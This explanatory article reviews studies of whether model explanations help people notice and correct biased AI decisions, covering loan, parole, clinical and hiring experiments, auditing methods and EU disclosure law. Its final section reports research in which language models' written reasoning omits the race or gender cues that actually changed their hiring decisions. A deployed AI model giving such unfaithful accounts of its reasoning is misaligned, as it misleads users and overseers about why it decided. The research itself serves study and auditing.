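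The table shows how the results of people who saw the bar charts differed from those of people who saw only the predictions. A dagger (†) marks a statistically significant difference.

| Effect of explanations | Model using gender | Model using university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | −0.89† | +0.11 |
| Cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points† | −3 points |
| Approval rate for women | −13 points† | −7 points† |
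| Approval rate for men | −4 points | 0 points |
| Demographic parity ratio | −0.13† | −0.10† |
| Accuracy | +4 points† | +2 points† |

The first two rows show that explanations helped people notice when the model used gender directly, but not when it used women's colleges. Participants who saw a long red bar beside "female" had an obvious reason to complain. Some people read a red bar beside a college as a comment on the college itself, and one wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". Without explanations, people relied more on their own ideas about which colleges were good.

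General trust in AI also made the proxy harder to notice. People who trusted AI more before the study rated the university model as fairer, but they didn't rate the model that used gender openly as any fairer. Men's and women's fairness ratings didn't differ significantly.

The rows on approvals show, more surprisingly, that explanations made people approve fewer women with both models, even though many who saw the gender model had recognised that it was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's answers. A participant could dislike the bar for gender and still find the rest of the chart convincing. But in their written reasons, some participants who saw the gender bar said they had tried to ignore it, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to approve her or stay neutral.

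The researchers had built the lower repayment rate for women into the data and scored decisions against it, so anyone who copied the model's bias would appear more accurate. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that explanations improved people's judgment of borrowers. The theorems raise the same difficulty. Gender predicted repayment in these data, so noticing that the model used it gave people a reason to object but didn't show them which predictions were wrong.

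### Telling people about the bias

Participants then learned that the model had failed the 80% rule, an American guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of discrimination. Some participants with the university model also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with men or women. The rest were told only that a model can discriminate through a proxy, such as postcode for race. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the change from the first ten to the second.

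| Input | Explanations? | What people learned | Fairness rating | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| University | No | Bias | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| University | No | Bias and link to gender | −0.42† | +0.06 |
| University | Yes | Bias | −0.43† | +0.10† |
| University | Yes | Bias and link to gender | −0.66† | +0.16† |

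Telling people about the model's bias had no significant effect on those who had no explanations. When those with the university model were also told about the link between colleges and gender, they thought worse of the model, but their decisions didn't change significantly. They may have been unable to act on the warning because they couldn't see how much the college had mattered in each case.

People who had both explanations and disclosures could see this. In the last row of the table, their approval rate for women rose by 10 points and their parity ratio by 0.16. Some overruled the model because the chart showed a large negative bar for a women's college. Others had trouble remembering which colleges were women's colleges.

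This improvement mostly offset the harm that the explanations had done. Goyal and colleagues found that people who had both explanations and disclosures recognised the bias better than people who had neither, but the two groups' parity ratios differed by no more than 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Practice or the study's own questions may also account for part of the before-and-after changes, because every participant received some disclosure and the questionnaire between the two halves asked about fairness.

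Across all conditions, people's decisions were more equal than the model's. But some people used the biased bars even after reading that the model discriminated. One reasoned that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". A display designed to show bias directly may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people made fairer parole decisions with such a display in a study of 48 non-experts.

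### Accurate information that leaves out race

A display can also contain plenty of accurate information but omit the fact that matters. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately outrageous model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still right 93.7% of the time, because most people in every group passed. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

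The team randomly assigned 83 people to one of three displays. All three showed a candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. The second display added the model's accuracy. The third also added charts of how the candidate compared with others and the real exam results of three similar candidates. Each participant saw eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass the exam.

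| | Third display | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two displays) |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% (other two displays) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two displays) |
| Trust in the model | 25.3 | 16.8 (first display) |

The information was true but did not reveal the model's rule. The accuracy figure looked impressive because the display didn't show that predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. The charts covered every fact in the profile, which suggested that the model used grades and class rank, although it used only race and gender. The three similar candidates were shown with their real results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to see that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

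Correll and colleagues also deliberately left out scores for the importance of each input, because these would have immediately revealed the model's bias. The study therefore shows how people respond when a developer fills the screen with other information, leaving them to work out the rule from only the eight predictions. It doesn't show that people overlook a high importance score for race.

With the first display, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, and fewer did so with the fuller displays. Nobody in any group correctly described the rule, and only three people got part of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the first display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, compared with 4.8 in each of the other two groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly, so the evidence that extra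 information makes a model seem fairer is weaker than the evidence that it makes people follow the model. The groups were also small.

Showing people the training data isn't a good substitute for attributions either. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025) describes three experiments, with 769 participants in total, on a system that recognises emotions in faces. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, participants failed to notice that every happy face in the skewed data was white and every unhappy one was Black. They judged bias mainly by whether the system performed worse for one race, which they could see only after it had made mistakes. Black participants were more likely to see the system as biased when all the unhappy faces were Black.

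## Do people decide more fairly when they see an explanation?

Someone who notices that a model is biased knows that some of its predictions are suspect, but not which ones. Suppose a lender's model rejects 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, and 20 of the rejected women would have repaid. A loan officer sees from a bar chart that the model counts being a woman against applicants, and decides to approve more women. If the officer can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, reversing 30 of the 60 rejections will approve about 10 women who would have repaid and 20 who wouldn't. Men and women now have the same approval rate, 70%, and wrongful rejections of women have fallen from 20 to about 10. But total mistakes about these 60 women have risen from 20 to about 30.

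The officer may not get that far, because the information shown can also make a biased prediction more persuasive. This happened in the loan study by Goyal and colleagues and the bar exam study by Correll and colleagues.

### Professors and teachers

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw a model's answer and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. One group saw no explanation. A second group saw LIME highlights from a model that used only words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw LIME highlights from a model that used only words that predict gender, including "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering".

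The team picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so the groups differed only in the words they saw highlighted. The models classified 8 of the 14 people correctly, and all six mistakes followed gender stereotypes. They labelled three of the four women who were professors as teachers, and three of the four men who were teachers as professors.

| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
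|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating, out of 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the model as less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. The gap between women and men professors was half as large as without highlights. But accuracy did not improve, and the small differences in the second row could easily be due to chance.

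The gap narrowed because people who saw gendered highlights were more willing to call a woman a professor and a man a teacher, whether or not it was true. They mistook fewer female professors for teachers, but more male ones. Participants in every group reversed wrong answers more often than right ones, but highlights did not make them better at telling the two apart.

A person who decided each biography by coin toss would, on average, show no gap between men and women, but would be right only half the time. When a model's mistakes are this lopsided, overriding it more often tends to narrow the gap, even if people are bad at picking which predictions to override.

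The job-related highlights had the opposite effect. People corrected fewer of the mistakes about men and wrongly reversed more of the correct answers about women, so the gaps widened. The highlighted words looked sensible, but the model gave the same answers as the one that used "husband". A developer could therefore make a model seem fairer by removing gendered words from its vocabulary, even if its answers stayed the same.

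People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the answers, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. But the extra overrides affected right and wrong answers about equally.

Several of these shifts in particular kinds of override were only marginally significant. The team also left out the model's mistakes that go against stereotypes, because they are less common in practice. If the model had mistaken women teachers for professors, for example, the same overrides could have widened the gap.

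### Clinicians who could have ignored the model

A person who can do the task reasonably well alone can ignore the model once they realise it is unreliable, even if they don't know which predictions are wrong. American regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians do this.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without a model's help, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians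 also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from working alone (95% confidence interval) |
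|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points of accuracy when they used the biased model, and the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians 4.1 points less accurate than they were on their own.

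The decline came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to make it obvious that the model was focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model.

The accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians missed the problem or noticed it and followed the model anyway. Clinicians had to infer from a bright patch over the bones that the model was using age. Three cases may also be too few for them to learn that a model is unreliable. The study surveyed relatively young clinicians online, and they might behave differently with a real patient and more time.

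With the standard model, heatmaps seemed to add a little accuracy. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that accuracy can rise simply because people follow a good model more closely, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. The gain from heatmaps may also be close to zero. A review of medical studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but this further rise was not statistically significant.

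### Recruiters who started out even-handed

People can also follow a biased model when their own choices would have been fairer. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with advice from a simulated language model. The applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how strongly the advice favoured some races over others. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people given no advice or neutral advice chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates.

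When the model's advice was moderately biased, people's choices shifted to match it, whether it favoured white or non-white applicants. When the advice was severely biased, people chose the candidates the model recommended about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) instead gives 90% as the upper figure for moderate bias. People followed the advice in both directions, so their own prejudices can't fully explain their choices.

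This experiment varied the recommendations, not the explanations, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped. It does show that an explanation would have to help recruiters notice a bias they could otherwise see only by comparing recommendations across many applicants. Because the applicants were equally qualified, no single recommendation was clearly a mistake. Employers often count on people to catch such problems. In a survey cited by HRD, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

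### Judging a model's fairness and acting on it

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) measured separately whether people could judge a model's fairness and whether they acted on that judgment. They trained a model on ProPublica's COMPAS data, without race or gender as inputs, and had 559 crowd workers each rate the risk of 30 defendants. Unlike the model, the workers could see each defendant's race and gender.

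Some workers had no help and others saw the model's risk score. Four more groups saw the score with one type of explanation:

- a full list of the inputs that raised or lowered the score, ordered by their Shapley values
- only the most influential input in each direction
- three invented profiles that would have received the opposite rating, which could differ from the defendant in any input
- three such profiles that could differ only in age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge

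The risk score alone closed 56% of the gap in prediction quality between unaided workers and the model. With explanations, the figure was 38% to 54%, so none improved on the score alone.

Each worker saw 30 defendants, and the racial gap in the model's errors was larger in some workers' sets than in others. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this gap as the difference between how often the model wrongly flagged black and white defendants who didn't reoffend. Workers whose sets had a larger gap rated the model as less fair, but only in the group that saw the full list. Race wasn't on the list, so these workers may have noticed the gap by comparing cases. The finding could also be luck, since it was the only significant result among five groups.

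Even these workers did not rely less on the model when it was less fair, although workers in every group relied on it more when it was more accurate for their defendants. No explanation significantly reduced the racial gap in the workers' own false alarms.

Many workers seem to have planned to correct the model's scores before they started. On average, every group that saw the scores lowered them more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points without an explanation and up to 0.59 points with one. One worker assumed that the algorithm would be racist and wrote, "I tended to downgrade its risk scores of African-American subjects". That worker had decided in advance which way to correct, like the loan officer who approves more women, but still had to guess which scores were too high.

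A different group of workers, who saw invented profiles that could differ in any input, did significantly better on the model's mistakes. Overall, their predictions were no better than those of workers who saw only the score, so they probably did worse by about as much on the cases the model got right.

### A display of the model's ethnic bias

None of these explanations explicitly showed which racial or ethnic group the model disadvantaged. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a study of parole decisions, reports much better results with a display that did. A dashed line on a chart marked the size and direction of the model's ethnic bias, and bars showed how much each input contributed to it.

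The 48 participants were lay Americans, in equal numbers of black and white men and women. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The team had copied each criminal history across race and sex, so that neither would help predict reoffending. Every participant decided some cases alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and the display, in varying order.

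The team averaged the size of each person's gap between groups, ignoring which group it favoured. The last row of the table, which was not part of the study, gives the average gap expected from luck alone if people have no bias and are right 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
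| Gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Accuracy gap expected from luck | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

All three gaps were smaller when people used the display than when they worked alone, and the reductions were statistically significant. The paper describes the improvement over recommendations alone as marginal.

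The last row suggests that the gaps may have shrunk because they were measured over more decisions. Someone who judges only four black and four white candidates can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 points. With four times as many decisions, chance differences largely average out and the expected gap halves. The observed gaps in accuracy are no larger than chance would produce, so they give little evidence that participants were initially biased or that the display made them fairer. The gaps by sex also shrank, although the display concerned only ethnicity. The researchers say they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions beforehand and found it non-significant, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

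Participants' decisions to deny parole also seemed to improve. The average share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants worked alone to 53% with recommendations and 63% with the display. But more than half of all denials by people working alone must have been correct, because half of the candidates reoffended and these people were right 60% of the time. The 45% average probably reflects how the team combined percentages from people who had denied parole only a few times.

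The advice itself wasn't biased, because the researchers designed the recommendations to be right half the time for every group. They generated the bias displays with random numbers, so a display of strong bias was as likely to accompany a good recommendation as a bad one and couldn't help participants choose which to override. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the display and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found the system harder to use with the display, though most could identify the amount of bias it showed (65% correct) and its direction (60%).

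### Why the results differ

The more convincing evidence for explanations comes from the study of gendered highlights and from the loan study, in which people approved more women once they had both bar charts and a warning about the bias. In both studies, people could tell which group the model was biased against, and they shifted their decisions in that group's favour. The clinicians' heatmaps didn't show which way to shift a decision. They showed only that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, and the right response was to disregard the model.

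The studies also measured success differently. Gaps between groups can narrow when people make fewer mistakes about one group but more about another, so a study that measures only gaps may report an improvement even if overall accuracy hasn't changed. Schoeffer and colleagues measured both and found a narrower gap with no gain in accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't improve when mistakes only shift between groups.

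Whether a narrower gap is worth having without better accuracy is partly a moral question. If a recruiter uses these guesses to decide who hears about a university job, the gendered highlights spread the lost opportunities more evenly between men and women. But a man who misses out because the recruiter overcorrected could reasonably complain, and the highlights can't help the recruiter avoid that mistake.

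## Which other tests show what a model relies on?

An auditor can check what a model relies on without asking anyone to interpret an explanation. The table lists four ways to do it.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | A suspected feature and a way to run the model | Proxies, and features nobody suspects |
| Comparison across groups | Decisions, each person's group and, for error rates, later outcomes | The cause of a gap, and reliance that leaves no gap |
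| Automated search | Training data and a way to run the model | Features that the search can't describe |
| Reading the model | The whole model, in a simple form | How the permitted inputs relate to race |

### Changing one feature

A paired test applies the definition of reliance directly:

1. Choose a suspected feature, such as race.
2. Copy a real case and change only that feature in the copy.
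3. Run the model on both versions and compare the outputs.
4. Repeat with many other cases.

The auditor doesn't need to see the model's code. They don't need data on anyone's real race either, because they can try every value.

An auditor should repeat the test on many cases because a feature's effect can depend on the rest of the input. If being black raises the score of half the defendants by 10 points and lowers the score of the rest by 10, the average change is zero, so the auditor should also count how many scores changed.

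If the model gives only yes-or-no answers, the auditor needs more pairs. Suppose race adds 2 points to a score from 0 to 100, the model flags everyone who scores at least 50, and scores are spread evenly. An auditor who could see the scores would need only one pair to detect the effect. But race changes the yes-or-no answer only for people who would otherwise score between 48 and 50, about 2% of cases. An auditor who sees only those answers has a 67% chance of finding no change in 20 pairs, and still has a 13% chance of finding none in 100.

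Text is harder to change cleanly. Deleting "Chicago" from a hotel review can leave a broken sentence, and replacing it with "Boston" adds a word that may itself affect the prediction. It's safer to try several replacements. Some features, such as a person's gender in a biography, are spread over many words, so the auditor has to change all of those words.

### What it means to change only race

Race may affect other inputs, and it isn't obvious whether a paired test should change those too. Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more arrests and doesn't take race as an input. Changing only a defendant's race then has no effect. But if police make an arrest for 75% of offences in one racial group and 50% in another, a defendant who commits four offences will have about three arrests in the first group and about two in the second, and the model will flag only the defendant in the first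 group. If the test also changes the arrests that follow from race, changing race does affect the prediction.

The narrow test shows what the program does, while the broad test shows whether the police and the program together would have treated the defendant differently if they had been of another race. To run the broad test, the auditor has to know what the defendant's record would have looked like in that case. Arrest data alone can't provide the 75% and 50% in the example, and for inputs such as education or employment, there may be no good estimate at all.

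The narrow test can create very odd cases. If an auditor changes a loan applicant from female to male but leaves a women's college on the form, the training data may have contained nothing like the resulting application, and the model's output may not reflect how it treats real applicants. (Critics of marginal Shapley values raise the same objection.) Changing the college instead would show whether the model relies on it, but the auditor would need separate data to establish that the college is a proxy for gender.

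### Comparing groups

People who can't run a model can still compare its results across groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. They need the decisions and each person's group to check demographic parity, and they also need later outcomes to compare error rates. But outcomes are often missing for the people a model rejects. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

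Small samples are a problem here too. With 100 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, luck alone produces a gap of 14 points or more about one time in twenty.

A larger sample makes a gap in outcomes between racial groups more certain but doesn't explain it, since a model can produce unequal outcomes without relying on race. An auditor can compare people who are alike in other ways, but the result then depends on which facts the auditor holds constant.

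Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south. In group A, 90% live in the north, and in group B, 90% live in the south. The lender therefore approves 76% of group A and 44% of group B. If an auditor compares only people from the same part of the city, the 32-point gap disappears and the lender seems to treat the groups equally. But the lender may have chosen to use postcodes because they separate the two groups, and holding postcode constant hides that use. If the auditor controls for too little, however, race can seem to explain a difference that comes from age or income.

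### Searching for features nobody suspects

Both of these tests start from a suspicion. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, tries to generate the suspicions automatically and then checks them with paired tests. Its main trial used models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It works in five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and suggests patterns that might be spurious. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
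2. **Clean up.** A second language model checks that each line of code does what its description says, and the first one repairs the faulty ones. After the removal of near-duplicates, 172 candidates remained.
3. **Check the data.** The program measures how strongly each pattern is associated with each label and keeps those with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in two separate parts of the data. (An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of the label are twice as high when the pattern is present.) It then selects the top ten.
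4. **Screen the model.** The program finds training examples in which the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually goes with, such as a second sentence that contains "not" but contradicts nothing. If the model answers "contradiction" more often here than when the pattern is absent, the pattern moves on to the last step.
5. **Verify.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second language model checks the answer. The program then compares the model's outputs on the original and edited texts. It counts the pattern as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

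The fourth step compares groups of examples rather than groups of people. It can't establish the cause, because sentences with "not" may differ from the others in other ways. All ten patterns passed this step for both BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edited texts separated the patterns that the models used from the rest. The table shows five of the ten patterns, with the falls in probability for BERT.

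| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall after removal | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never" | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
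| One sentence has a word like "never", the other only one like "all" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 points | Yes | No |
| First has "always", "all" or "every", second has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

The pattern in the last row had the highest odds ratio, but the test didn't show that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model won't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this row is weak evidence for it. The pattern is so rare that the test had only 27 edited examples, and the fall of 7.4 points was about as large as the one for "not". They calculate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time.

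They also tested the system on a filter for toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it selected contained words for identity groups, such as "black", "muslim" or terms for sexual orientation. Together, these patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the data, missing only "male" and "female", although the system had no access to those annotations. A simpler search, which ranked single words by their association with toxicity, returned only insults.

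Removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered BERT's estimate that a comment was toxic by 48.5 points. That figure is an upper limit on the effect of the identifiers alone, because when a comment contained several of the ten patterns tested, the edits removed them together. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still relied on nine of the ten.

Derogatory words like "idiot" had the largest effect of any pattern, at 66.8 points. Whether this feature is spurious is debatable, since calling someone an idiot is a fairly central case of a toxic comment. After the system detects that a filter relies on a word, a person still has to decide whether the word should count.

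The verification step depends on edits that don't change the correct answer. A reviewer checked 100 edits and found that 94 left the answer unchanged and 98 removed the pattern. The whole search for the sentence task cost less than $10 in language model fees. The search also helped improve the filter. After the researchers retrained the last layer of BERT on examples balanced by nine of these patterns, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% on the worst group using hand-assigned labels.

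The search can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, which rules out most differences of topic or style. A mention of "Chicago" would be easy to express, but verifying its effect would be difficult for hotel reviews. Someone has to confirm that the edited review is still as fake or as genuine as it was, and neither people nor language models can tell. The same problem applies to any discovery task. At best, an auditor could make very small edits and assume that they don't change the correct label.

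### Models simple enough to read

All of these tests are experiments on the model. Cynthia Rudin, who led the attempt to reconstruct COMPAS, argues that for important decisions developers should build models that people can read from start to finish. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, points out that an explanation of a complicated model can't match it in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

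The usual defence of complicated models is that they are more accurate. Rudin replies that when the data are a table of meaningful facts, the difference is often small or absent. Her example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone in the Broward County data will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
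3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm found these rules, and their predictions are right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as those of COMPAS. Anyone can do a paired test on the rules mentally. They predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, so the model relies on sex. They don't include race, so the model doesn't rely on it. A 30-year-old with 12 prior offences can see that having 11 would not have changed the prediction but having 3 would have, whereas Eric Loomis could not learn anything like this about his COMPAS score.

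But a readable model can still use proxies. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the third rule will flag more of them, and an auditor can't tell this from the rule's wording. Even the simpler, age-only model that Rudin's team tested was as unfair as COMPAS. Reading the rules shows an auditor which inputs count and how, so the auditor can concentrate on whether those inputs are acceptable. The auditor still needs data on race to find out how the rules affect each group.

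Short rules are also less useful for photographs and long texts, where a single pixel or word means little. The linear detector of fake reviews is partly readable, but its weight on "Chicago" doesn't show whether the word is a spurious feature.

### What the law lets outsiders obtain

Companies seldom let outsiders run or inspect their models, so what outsiders can learn depends largely on what the law requires companies to disclose. European law requires the most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this phrase means.

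In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. It said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

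The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and the company must give one even if the calculation is complicated. But it has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula or a description of every step isn't enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which in effect means running a paired test on its own model and reporting the outcome.

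A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court found that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

The ruling also applies to some companies that only supply a score. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

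The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes a decision with a model's help. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

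It is less clear when people can use this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier and did not change the article. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general starting date stayed the same. The right therefore formally applies already. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model counts yet. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

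If a lender's model took race as an input, an honest explanation under the GDPR should reveal it, because the applicant is entitled to know which of their data the company used. The AI Act's "main elements" might not include race if it had only a small weight, even though a small weight can decide a close case. If the model used postcode as a proxy for race, the applicant might learn that they would have been approved if they lived elsewhere. That wouldn't show that the postcode stands in for race, and one person's explanation can't show how the model treats everyone else.

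To check for that, someone needs data on many people's race, which the GDPR treats as specially sensitive. The European Union's 2026 amendment now lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they may not give anyone else access. A bank can therefore test its own model for racial bias, but the amendment doesn't require it to do so or let it share the underlying data with a journalist or a rejected applicant.

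Public bodies that enforce equality law have a better chance of seeing the results. The amendment lets them obtain, through the national authority that supervises AI systems, documents that companies keep under the AI Act. If a company has recorded the results of its bias tests, an equality body can ask for them.

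## Do language models say so when race or gender sways them?

When asked to judge a job application, a language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. It writes this reasoning the way it writes everything else, by predicting one piece of text after another. Nothing guarantees that the reasoning names every factor that affected the decision, though readers naturally take it as an explanation. If a candidate's name makes the model more favourable, the name can also affect the reasoning, for example by making a lack of experience seem less serious. The reasoning then supports the decision without mentioning the name.

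Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration involving social stereotypes in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They asked models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, with weak evidence about each. When they swapped the evidence between the two people, models sometimes still picked the person who fitted the stereotype, and cited whichever evidence now supported that answer. The explanations sounded sensible but didn't mention the stereotype.

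### Hiring with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked language models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

When the prompt was simple, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. With details about Meta, for example, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

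Asking for written reasoning before the decision removed this gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers then searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never mentioned this.

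Removing names from résumés wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even without them, open models favoured candidates in an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, also found that cues associated with Chinese candidates on anonymised résumés, such as Mandarin and robotics clubs, went with better outcomes, although a robotics club could be relevant to some jobs.

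### A search for unmentioned factors

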